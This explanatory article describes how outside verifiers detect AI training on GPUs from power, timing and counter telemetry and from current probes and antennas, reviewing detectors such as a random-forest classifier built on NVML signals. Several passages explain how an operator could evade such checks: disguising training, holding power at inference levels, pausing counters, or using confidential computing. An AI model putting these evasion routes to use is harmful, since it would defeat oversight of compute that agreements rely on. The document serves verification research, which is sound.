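# Inferring AI workload type and model architecture from accelerator telemetry and side channels

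## What a chip does in training, fine-tuning and inference

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the large matrix multiplications that AI models consist of. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator's power draw, memory use, timing and electromagnetic emissions change with the work it does, so an observer can infer the work from these signals. Some of the signals are telemetry, which is data that the chip and its software report about themselves. Others are side channels, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal something about it without being its output. The observer here is a verifier, an outside party that wants to know what a chip is doing and cannot rely on the word of the operator, who runs the chip and controls its software.

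Interest in the problem comes from proposals to regulate AI through its hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system for checking that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Shavit argues that rival companies or countries might all prefer to test their models more carefully, but still cut corners because none of them can see what the others do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to states, and divides the verifier's job into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The concern in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) is that an operator will quietly switch existing hardware to training.

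Shavit's design relies on firmware that saves occasional snapshots of a model's weights. Baker and colleagues add sensors outside the chip as one of six layers of verification. Both approaches are limited because, as Shavit points out, training a useful model and training a criminal one take the same chips and differ at most in code and data. Physical signals can reveal the kind of computation but not its purpose.

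### A training step

A language model with 7 billion parameters, also called weights, has 7 billion numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats one step many times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides this step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update.

In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass requires about 2 operations per parameter, or 14 billion operations per token for this model.

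The backward pass works out how each weight should change to make the prediction better. Suppose a layer computes C = AB, where A is the incoming data and B the layer's weights, and call the model's error L. The chip now needs two products:

- ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), the gradient, which gives the change needed in this layer's weights
- ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, the error signal that the layer before it needs

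Each of the two products takes as many operations as the original multiplication, so the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives a total of 6 operations per parameter per token this way, with 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is 42 billion operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the same rule.

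The rule is an approximation that leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Attention takes a growing share of the work as texts get longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the backward-to-forward ratio close to 2 to 1 for deep networks with large batches, but finds ratios from 1 to 1 up to 3 to 1 in other settings. The operation count also depends on the operator's choices. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. A program that recomputed everything would run the forward pass twice and perform about 8 operations per parameter.

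The optimizer update then changes the weights. It does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data, so its speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. With the common Adam optimizer, Hugging Face counts 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and the running averages that Adam keeps. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an NVIDIA H100. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current into an NVIDIA H200 and found that the update generally appears as a brief, deep dip between fairly flat stretches of forward and backward work. Of the three phases, the update did the most to distinguish training from other workloads.

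In large runs, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and the copies must exchange and average their gradients before each update. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a data centre in which power is high while the chips compute and low while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on a batch of 4 million tokens, roughly the size Meta used for the first Llama models, takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A thousand NVIDIA A100 chips, each running at half its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, would need 1.1 seconds.

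How far the power falls in each cycle depends on how the training run is engineered. Hugging Face advises trainers to overlap the exchange with the backward pass so that chips are never idle, which would make the dip shallower. But full overlap gets difficult beyond about 512 GPUs because signals take too long to travel round the network. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated traces, so their figures for the dip are assumptions drawn from earlier work on power grids.

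### Fine-tuning and gradient accumulation

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the chip goes through the step above with the same computation per token, so a single step is no different from one in the original training. The jobs do differ in scale. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, fine-tuning also ran at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 for training, and its power dropped much further between bursts of work.

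Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the training step by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The error signal still travels back through every layer, but the chip no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights. That removes 2 of the 6 operations per parameter and leaves about 28 billion operations per token for the example model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The optimizer update, which is the clearest sign of training, shrinks far more. If the added weights come to 1% of the model, their gradients and running averages fit in about a gigabyte, and the update finishes almost immediately.

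Gradient accumulation makes weight updates less frequent. The operator splits a batch into micro-batches, usually to save memory, runs the forward and backward passes on each in turn, and updates the weights once at the end. With eight micro-batches, the chip runs eight forward and backward passes for every update and, if the software is efficient, exchanges gradients only once. An observer who watches too briefly may see no update. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the number of micro-batches so that a full cycle always fitted inside their five-second recordings. For three of their larger models, a cycle took between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds.

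### Inference

Inference uses a trained model and needs no backward pass or weight update. For a language model, it has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass through all the weights for each new token.

Prompt processing and decoding both take the example model about 14 billion operations per token, but they are limited by different parts of the chip. *Inference Arithmetic* considers a system that can do 3,958 trillion operations and read 6.7 terabytes from memory per second. At one byte per weight, the system takes about 1 millisecond to read the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If it decoded for a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time while it read weights from memory. A 1,000-token prompt keeps those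 units busy because each weight is used a thousand times per reading, which takes 3.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time when the system processes about 295 tokens at once.

Arithmetic therefore usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured this split, and *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. However, *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, shows that decode shifts towards the arithmetic limit when a chip serves many users in one batch, and that prefill shifts towards the memory limit when prompts are very short. Large batches only partly relieve the memory limit, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*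 (2026), because each user's conversation has its own cache of earlier results, which the chip must read separately.

Prefill is hard for a verifier to distinguish from training because it processes many tokens through the same matrices in parallel, as the forward pass of training does. Gargiulo and Kulp designed their comparison around this similarity. Their inference recordings are prefill-style passes at the same batch size as training, with no decoding, so only the backward pass and the weight update distinguish the two. This is a stricter test than comparing training with decode, but it leaves decode untested.

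Most ordinary serving is easier to tell from training. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* found that decode accounts for nearly all the energy used in inference, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, spend even more of their time in decode. But if an operator mainly processes long documents, or sets some chips aside for prefill, its legitimate work looks much like the forward pass of a training step.

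### The marks each phase leaves

| Phase | What sets the pace | Power | Memory | Traffic between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass (training) | Arithmetic | High | Intermediate results pile up | Light, unless the weights are split across chips |
| Backward pass | Arithmetic | High | Intermediate results clear, gradients build up | Gradients, where exchange overlaps with computing |
| Gradient exchange | Network | Lower while chips wait | Little change | Heavy |
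| Optimizer update | Memory bandwidth | Brief dip | Weights, gradients and running averages all in use | Little in the simplest set-up |
| Prefill | Arithmetic | High, in bursts as prompts arrive | Cache fills | Lighter than in training |
| Decode | Memory bandwidth | Varies, with no steady rhythm | Cache grows with each token | Lighter than in training |

The power column needs the most caution. A chip waiting on memory can draw as much power as one that is busy computing, because moving data takes energy too. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) measured prefill and decode on a laptop GPU and a small embedded one and found about the same average power in both. Data-centre chips may behave differently. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training. Power also depends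 on how busy the chip is. Training takes three times as much computation as inference per token, but a chip that trains on few tokens can still use less energy than one that serves many users.

The regularity of a chip's activity is the better clue to whether it is training or serving a model. Training repeats nearly the same step for weeks, whereas serving software adds and drops requests at every decoding step, so the work never follows a regular pattern.

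### Type, identity and quantity

A verifier may want to know what type of work a chip is doing, which network it is running, or how much computation it has done. Rahman and Tajdari address the first question by asking whether a GPU is training a model. A verifier needs that answer to check compliance with an agreement that restricts training but permits inference. The verifier needs to identify the network when an operator has declared a particular model and the verifier suspects that another is running in its place. In that case, the signals must reveal the network's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers.

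Some rules apply only above a set amount of computation, so enforcing them requires knowing how many operations a workload performs. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 A100s about a year at full speed. A detector that recognises training within five seconds does not measure that total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies only the amount of computation. This is difficult to infer from power draw because some operations use more energy than others, so the same power reading is consistent with many different amounts of work.

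### How to read a detector's results

Most studies of workload type use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. The researchers run known workloads, cut the recorded signal into windows, usually some seconds long, and reduce each window to a few dozen numbers, such as its average power or how strongly the signal repeats. They then fit the classifier to separate training from everything else using combinations of these numbers. Rahman, Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp all settled on a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees into a score. The classifier flags any window that scores above a chosen threshold. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also tests a signature check, which learns only from permitted work and flags anything that departs from it.

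A detector's detection rate is the share of training windows it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows it flags. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1% on workloads that nobody had tried to disguise. At that false-alarm rate, a chip that ran only permitted work and was judged every 30 seconds would be flagged about 90 times a day. Raising the threshold reduces false flags, but the detector then misses more training.

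Accuracy, the share of all windows that the detector labels correctly, can overstate how well it performs. Of Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 recordings of undisguised work, 510 were training, so a detector that labeled every recording as training would score 55%. They therefore also report a macro-averaged F1 score. F1 combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The macro average gives every class equal weight, regardless of how many recordings it has.

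These figures mean little unless the test data are new to the classifier. Two windows from the same run look almost identical, so a classifier trained on one will recognise the other. Rahman and Tajdari therefore put each run's windows entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. They also held out whole GPU models to test whether the classifier worked on chips absent from the training data, and Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole language models.

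In the hardest version of the test, researchers fit the classifier to every disguise but one and test it on the one they left out, because an operator who wants to hide training will probably try something the verifier has not anticipated. When Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the classifier's inner workings, the refitted classifier caught all of the resulting disguises that were among its examples and between 43% and 87% of those that were not.

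## Choosing a signal to measure

The verifier has to choose which instrument will supply the classifier's readings. Some instruments are software that comes with the chip and runs on the operator's machines, while others are sensors that the verifier can buy, attach and own. Their sampling rates also differ widely. A training step often lasts about a second, and an instrument has to take more than two readings per step to trace the signal's rise and fall, so one that reads once a second is too slow.

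| Instrument | What it records | How often | Cost to the workload | Who controls it | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML, NVIDIA's basic telemetry library | Power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds, traffic to the server, how busy the chip is | Usually once a second; new power values about 10 times a second | None measurable | Operator | Every NVIDIA GPU with a working driver |
| DCGM, NVIDIA's data-centre counters | Activity of arithmetic units, memory and links | Once a second by default, 10 times at most | Low | Operator's administrators | Whole clusters, chip by chip |
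| Kernel profiler (Nsight Compute) | Detailed event counts for each program the GPU runs | Every program | Work takes 2 to 54 times as long | Operator's administrators | Up to 32 at once |
| Current probe on a supply cable | Changes in current | 10 million times a second | None | Verifier | One |
| Electromagnetic antenna | Fields from the chip and its power circuits | Set by the receiver, up to millions of times a second | None | Verifier | Those within range |
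| Server, rack or facility meter | Total power | 1 to 10 times a second for server meters | None | Whoever owns the meter | All those behind the meter |

### Built-in telemetry

NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, comes with the driver. Rahman and Tajdari used it to read nine values once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, the memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection between the card and the rest of the server. The readings are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 and need no special setup. None exposes weights, training data or code, so an operator has less reason to object to them than to having its software inspected.

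The power reading comes from a sensor on the circuit board, which calculates current from the small voltage across a resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied this sensor on more than 70 GPUs. They ran a program that switched between high and low power at a chosen rate, and checked the reported values on some cards against an external meter that logged 5,000 readings a second. On the A100, the reading updated every 100 milliseconds but averaged only the last 25, so 75% of the running time went unmeasured. One A100 reported anything from 80 to 200 watts for the same code. The H100's "instant" power reading behaves the same way, but its default reading is an average over a full second.

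Either setting can hide an optimizer update. Updating the 7-billion-parameter model involves going through about 112 GB of data, which takes an H200 at least 23 milliseconds at its memory read speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. With the A100's sampling pattern, a power dip that short can fall entirely between two samples. A one-second average includes the dip, but if power halves for 40 milliseconds, the average drops by only 2%.

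Yang and colleagues reduced such errors by running the same work many times with short delays, so that the samples landed on different parts of it. For one test load on the A100, the spread of the energy error fell from as much as 30% to under 5%. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in training, likewise repeats each piece of work for five seconds to get a reliable reading. A verifier cannot insert delays into somebody else's job, but training repeats its step thousands of times, so the samples in a long recording will usually cover every part of the step.

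NVIDIA's documentation used to list its power readings as accurate to within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues instead found errors of about 5% of the reading, or up to 35 watts on a 700-watt chip, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that the documentation now gives the 5% figure. The error was a nearly constant proportion of the reading on any one card, so the readings reliably showed rises and falls in power. The proportion differed between cards, which matters more to a verifier adding up energy than to one looking for a pattern. Yang and colleagues tested cards from before the current Blackwell generation. *PowerSensor3* (2025) still puts the refresh rate of NVIDIA's sensors at about 10 times a second.

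NVML also keeps a running total of energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this total because one-second power averages blur short bursts of decoding. The difference between two readings is the energy used between them, however long the gap, so a verifier who polls rarely can still measure how much energy was used, though not when in the gap it was used.

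### A check against the wall socket

Rahman and Tajdari tested NVML's power readings on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 GPU. They plugged the computer into a consumer smart plug that logged the whole machine's power once a second, ran 49 workloads, and collected 13,571 pairs of readings. For the 3,698 pairs from ordinary workloads, the best-fitting line was:

wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W

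When NVML reported an extra 100 watts, the computer therefore drew about an extra 97 watts at the wall, and the 76 watts are the power used by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari take the slope as confirmation that NVML tracks the GPU's real power.

That interpretation is a little generous. A computer's power supply loses some of the power it draws as heat, often around a tenth, so accurate GPU readings should produce a slope closer to 1.1. The GPU's sensor may read high, or noise and small timing mismatches may have flattened the line. The typical distance between a wall reading and the line was 38 watts. The comparison supports NVML's accuracy to within perhaps 10% on one desktop card. In the external-meter tests by Yang and colleagues, which included a data-centre A100, most cards were within 5%.

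With all 13,571 pairs, the slope rises to 1.50. Most of the added pairs came from disguised training, and several of the disguises kept the CPU busy. In those runs, the machine drew 180 to 230 watts beyond what NVML reported for the GPU, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. A verifier who relied on NVML alone would miss this extra power draw because NVML covers only the GPU.

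### Counters inside the chip

NVML's basic utilization figure measures how busy a GPU is but gives little information about what it is doing. Performance counters, hardware registers that count events inside the chip, give more detail. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects them across a cluster. The DCGM manual page *Profiling* lists the share of cycles in which the tensor cores (the chip's matrix-multiplication units) are active, the share in which data moves to or from memory, and the bytes per second over PCIe and over NVLink, the fast link between GPUs. Together, these counters cover a training step's arithmetic, its memory traffic and, within a server, its gradient exchange.

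DCGM reports each value as an average, once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. These averages can be ambiguous. Tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip ran at full load the whole time, or that the whole chip did so for a fifth of the time. Some GPUs also cannot collect every counter at once, so DCGM cycles through them, and at high sampling rates some values come back as zero.

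Large clusters already run this kind of monitoring. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues) analyses a month of DCGM readings, covering 75,703 jobs, from Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with 1,792 GPU nodes of four A100s each. Perlmutter's administrators set the sampling interval at 10 seconds, and users cannot change it. Each sample spans several training steps, so the readings don't show the cycle of individual steps, but a verifier could still compare the average load on tensor cores and memory.

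Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML has offered similar counters through an interface called GPM. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) compares GPM with Nsight Compute. GPM's raw figures for how active and how full the chip's processing blocks were differed from Nsight Compute's by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Much of the gap arose because the chip's clock speed changes as it works, and correcting for this reduced the differences to 2 and 1 points. A verifier who trains a classifier on raw GPM values may therefore be training it partly on clock speeds.

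### Why profilers cannot run all the time

A kernel is one small program that a GPU runs, such as a single matrix multiplication. Nsight Compute, a tool that helps developers speed up their code, makes kernels run one at a time so it can measure each one. If a developer requests more counts than the hardware can collect in one run, it runs the kernel again.

Profiling with hardware counters is slow. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown from NVIDIA's profilers at 2 to 10 times, and more when a developer collects several counters. Rahman and Tajdari attribute a much higher overhead, 1,200% to 5,300%, to WAVE, a system that identifies inference workloads from 24 Nsight Compute counters per kernel. WAVE's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, lists tests on two consumer GPUs and the H100. With the overhead Rahman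 and Tajdari give, work takes 13 to 54 times as long, so a 90-day training run would last between 3 and 13 years. No operator would accept that for continuous monitoring. Profiling also changes the behavior it measures, because kernels that normally overlap have to wait for one another.

Sampling is the obvious way around this. McDougall and colleagues designed a system that profiles only a small fraction of kernels, and they estimate an average slowdown of 0.045% in a simulated fleet of 100,000 GPUs. But the system is meant to show chip designers how heavily real applications use each part of the hardware, so it can combine a few kernels from each of many users running the same application. A verifier would get only scattered fragments from any one chip. It could instead take occasional full profiles, but the operator could tell from the slowdown exactly when it was taking them.

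### Who may read the counters

Any user of a machine can read NVML's basic values, but ordinary users have no access to performance counters by default. Both Nsight Compute and DCGM's profiling counters need administrator rights. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page named after the error message, traces the restriction to a November 2018 security notice, which responded to research on side-channel attacks against GPUs. One user can use the counters to learn what another is computing, which is also why a verifier wants them.

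Drivers from version R610 onward let an administrator grant counter access to a single account. A verifier could then read the counters without being able to change anything else on the machine, but the administrator still works for the operator and can withdraw the permission. An administrator can also pause DCGM's counters with one command, which leaves blank values for every GPU under the same DCGM service. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this when they use Nsight tools, which compete for the same hardware, so a gap in the record does not by itself prove that the operator is hiding something.

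Some of these tools do not work under confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU protects a customer's data and code even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for Nsight Compute states that the profiler does not work in any version of the mode, and NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that Nsight tools do not work in the multi-GPU version. According to a guide for operators (NVIDIA, 2025), the usual function for timing work on the GPU becomes inaccurate. The guide has operators change settings through a command-line tool built on NVML, so that library still runs, but the guide does not list which readings remain available. Like the profiler, DCGM uses hardware counters, so a verifier should test it on a protected chip before relying on it.

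### Sensors outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded their H200 with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire windings that closes around a power cable without touching the metal inside. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field induces a voltage in the coil:

V = M × (dI/dt)

Here I is the current, t is time, and M is a constant that depends on the coil. A circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the changes in current. If the current is steady, dI/dt is zero and the coil produces no voltage, however large the current. A Rogowski coil can therefore measure how a chip's power varies, but not how much power it uses.

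Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds to changes between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so it can't directly measure a training cycle that repeats about once a second. But the current into a GPU carries a fast ripple whose strength follows the load. They calculated that strength every 2 milliseconds or less and recovered the training cycle, including the dip at the optimizer update. They took 10 million samples a second, which at two bytes per sample produces 1.7 terabytes per chip per day. Nearly all of the signal from AI work lay below 20 kHz, so a permanent monitor could sample far more slowly.

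The coil went around the card's supply cable, so it missed any power drawn through the PCIe slot. A card can draw up to 75 watts that way, an eighth of the H200 NVL's 600-watt limit. Many data-centre GPUs are modules that plug into a shared board and have no such cable, so a verifier would have to measure them elsewhere. Other sensors avoid the coil's problem with steady current. Hall-effect sensors respond to the magnetic field itself, and the external meter that Yang and colleagues used passes the current through a resistor. To fit that meter, however, somebody has to unplug the card and connect the meter between it and the power supply.

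The price of external sensors is a minor obstacle. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site for small research grants, Rahman plans to test whether they can replace NVML readings, which an operator could forge. The budget includes $150 for a Rogowski coil, $5 for each Hall-effect sensor and $400 for a thermal camera, compared with $900 for each GPU, a consumer card from 2020.

An antenna needs no contact with the cable. Rapidly changing currents in the chip and its power circuits create electromagnetic fields, which induce a small voltage in a nearby loop or antenna. Gargiulo and Kulp, as well as Rahman and Tajdari, cite earlier research that used such emissions to work out the structure of neural networks. But an antenna also picks up every other source in range. In a server with eight GPUs a few centimetres apart, a verifier would have to separate the fields of neighbouring chips, which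 may be running the same job.

A single power meter can cover many chips. Most servers already contain one. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), for example, read total power once a second from the management controller of a server with two Blackwell GPUs, along with separate figures for the main processor, memory and fans. But that controller belongs to the operator. A verifier could install its own meter instead. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) did this with a calibrated meter on the four power supplies of a four-H100 server, which took a reading every 100 milliseconds, accurate to roughly 0.1%.

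One meter at a rack or a building's main supply replaces thousands of sensors, but the signals of individual chips blend together. In a hall with a thousand 700-watt GPUs, each GPU accounts for 0.1% of the GPUs' total power, which is no more than the error of that laboratory instrument. A facility meter can still detect a large training run if the chips' power draw rises and falls together.

### Many slow signals or one fast one

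A verifier can use NVML to read nine signals from every chip at almost no cost, but the readings are slow and the operator's software delivers them. A current probe measures only one signal, but it does so millions of times faster, and the operator can alter that signal only by changing the work itself. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the verifier would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

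Whether NVML or an independent signal is better depends on who the verifier is. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a tenant who rents GPUs from a company or state that owns them. A cloud provider checking on tenants controls the underlying machines, so NVML may be enough. The provider can lose this advantage under confidential computing, where NVIDIA's guide places the GPU driver inside the tenant's part of the machine and warns against installing one on the provider's side. A foreign inspector checking on a data centre's owner does not control the machines. For the inspector, NVML readings are only as trustworthy as the protection around them, and an independent signal justifies the work of installing and guarding a sensor, at least on a sample of the chips.

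## Classifying workloads from built-in counters

Supercomputer centres want to classify workloads from built-in readings so that they can give each job suitable hardware. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released a set of recordings and invited other researchers to beat their results at identifying which neural network a job was training. They ran common networks on a cluster of 224 servers, each with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs, and labeled every job with its network. The 3,430 jobs covered 26 networks, from image classifiers to small language models such as BERT. Some jobs used several GPUs, so there are more than 17,000 recordings. Each lasts 60 seconds and has about nine readings a second of seven values: how busy the GPU and its memory were, free and used memory, two temperatures, and power.

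Tang and colleagues' best method reduced each recording to 28 numbers. A recording is a table M with 540 rows, one for each reading, and seven columns. They put the columns on a common scale and computed MᵀM, a 7-by-7 table of how much each column varied and how closely each pair of columns rose and fell together. This table is symmetric, so only 28 of its 49 entries are distinct. From these, a random forest identified the network correctly for 93.0% of recordings from the middle of a job. The most common network accounts for only about 7% of jobs. On recordings of a job's first minute, accuracy fell to 81.8%, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same whatever network follows.

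This was a cooperative setting, in which the researchers chose, ran and labeled the jobs and nobody disguised anything. Tang and colleagues split the recordings 80/20 into training and test data, but they mention no rule for keeping recordings from all the GPUs of one job in the same set, so some test recordings may have had near-duplicates in the training data. For a verifier, the larger problem is that every labeled job was AI training. Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge as evidence that classifiers can separate AI from other computing, but its data include no labeled examples of other computing or of inference.

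### A training detector built on NVML

Rahman and Tajdari published their own detector in June 2026. It uses the nine NVML signals, read once a second, to detect whether a GPU is training a model. To build it, they made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models from four chip generations, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. The runs cover about 150 different workloads (the paper's counts vary from 149 to 162) and last about three minutes on average.

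| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, GPT-2, LoRA, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters split across several GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models of up to 671 billion parameters, image generation, speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

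Training makes up 62% of the runs, so a detector that always answered "training" would be right about that often.

### Why a fixed rule fails

A simple rule would be easier to write into an agreement than a classifier with hundreds of decision trees. One candidate is based on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Cankur's dissertation *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (2026) uses arithmetic intensity to sort jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer into those limited by arithmetic and those limited by memory. The sorting relies on the roofline model:

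attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Below the intensity at which the two limits are equal, memory bandwidth sets the pace.

If each weight takes one byte and there is no other memory traffic, a forward pass over N tokens performs 2N operations per byte read. Decoding for a single user therefore performs 2 operations per byte, while prefill on a 1,000-token prompt and the forward pass of a training step on 1,000 tokens both perform 2,000. A rule based on this ratio could easily separate decoding from the training pass, but it could not separate prefill from the training pass.

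Rahman and Tajdari tested the rule on an H100. They measured the range of intensities that training covers, then ran 286 configurations of other work chosen as hard cases. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within training's range. Image classifiers entered the range as their batches grew, and vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, were in it even when processing one image at a time. Prefill with GPT-2 at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while decode remained limited by memory. A real data centre would run a different mix of work, so the 35% is not a false-alarm rate. But a server that ran only prefill could trigger false alarms continuously.

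Average GPU utilization is also a poor way to identify AI jobs. In Cankur's data from 2023, AI jobs mostly averaged either above 70% or below 10%. Variation in utilization was more useful. Cankur measures it as 1 minus the ratio of average to peak utilization, so a GPU that stays at its peak scores 0. AI jobs clustered around 0.2 and other jobs around 0.9. The labels are rough because Cankur identified AI jobs by keywords such as "pytorch" in their launch commands, and the keywords cover both training and inference. Even so, the result supports using a detector that tracks how the readings change over time.

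### 166 features and two decisions

Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into overlapping windows, which in the main tests are 30 seconds long and start every 15 seconds. For each window they calculate 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, with 13 for each of the nine signals, such as the average, the maximum and the spread. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which show whether power, utilization or memory use repeats. For a signal x with average x̄, the autocorrelation at a lag of k seconds is:

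r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

If power rises and falls every 10 seconds, readings 10 seconds apart are similar, so r(10) is high, while r(5) is usually negative. The lags used are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The remaining features include the slope of memory use, the share of time the GPU is idle, and the strength of any slow cycle in power.

Readings this slow miss the detail of a single training step but can pick up slower patterns, such as a pause after each pass through the training data. They can also make a fast cycle look like a slow one. If power follows a cycle of 1.1 seconds and the sensor takes one brief sample a second, each sample lands a little earlier in the cycle than the one before, and the readings form a wave that repeats every 11 seconds. A sensor that averages over a full second, as the H100's does by default, would flatten most of that wave. Rahman and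 Tajdari do not measure how much each effect contributes.

The version of the detector they would deploy has two random forests. The first classifies a workload as machine learning or other work, and the second classifies machine learning workloads as training or inference. A single three-way classifier could mislabel machine learning when its scores are close. For example, if it scored training at 0.35, inference at 0.25 and other work at 0.40, it would output "other", even though the two kinds of machine learning together scored 0.60. With two forests, the first would label the workload machine learning and the second would probably label it training.

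The first forest uses every feature, because AI work tends to fill the GPU's memory and draw a lot of power. For the second, Rahman and Tajdari remove the averages, percentiles, minimums, maximums and ranges of power, memory and clock speed. With these absolute levels, the forest might learn that 600 watts means training only because the large training jobs among its examples ran on powerful chips. An operator could also hide training by holding power at a level typical of inference. Relative measures carry over better from one chip to another. For example, a GPU that alternates evenly between 300 and 500 watts varies by 25% around its average, as does one that alternates evenly between 150 and 250 watts.

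Dropping the levels is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that no disguise can escape the energy constraint, since training takes three times as much computation per token as inference. But NVML does not report how many tokens a GPU has processed, so an operator who accepts slower training can stay within the energy use of a busy inference chip. Energy use therefore limits how much training an operator can hide on each chip, but does not reveal a small amount.

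Rahman and Tajdari don't report a separate accuracy for the two-forest version. Their main results appear to come from a single forest of 400 trees that uses all 166 features to separate training from everything else, so it is unclear how much accuracy the second forest loses without the levels. The single forest scored 98.2%, nearly the same as another method based on decision trees (98.1%). Logistic regression, which adds up the features using a fixed weight for each, scored only 89.8%, so combinations of features carry some of the information.

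### What each accuracy figure measures

The paper reports several accuracy figures between 92% and 100%. They come from different tests.

| Accuracy | The classifier's examples | What it had to classify |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | Four-fifths of all runs, ordinary and disguised | The remaining fifth |
| 97.6% | All ordinary workloads but one | The workload left out |
| 99.8% to 100% | Runs on eight GPU models | Runs on the ninth |
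| 95.2% | Ordinary work and all families of disguise but one | The family left out, averaged over 18 families |
| 92.2% | The same | The same, with two white-box families added |

The 98.2% figure must include disguised training, although Rahman and Tajdari present it as a baseline for undisguised work. The test covers 1,396 runs, and they made only 983 without a disguise. The 98.9% detection rate comes from the same test, so it also covers both ordinary and disguised training. The 3.1% false-alarm rate comes from inference and non-AI work, none of which was disguised.

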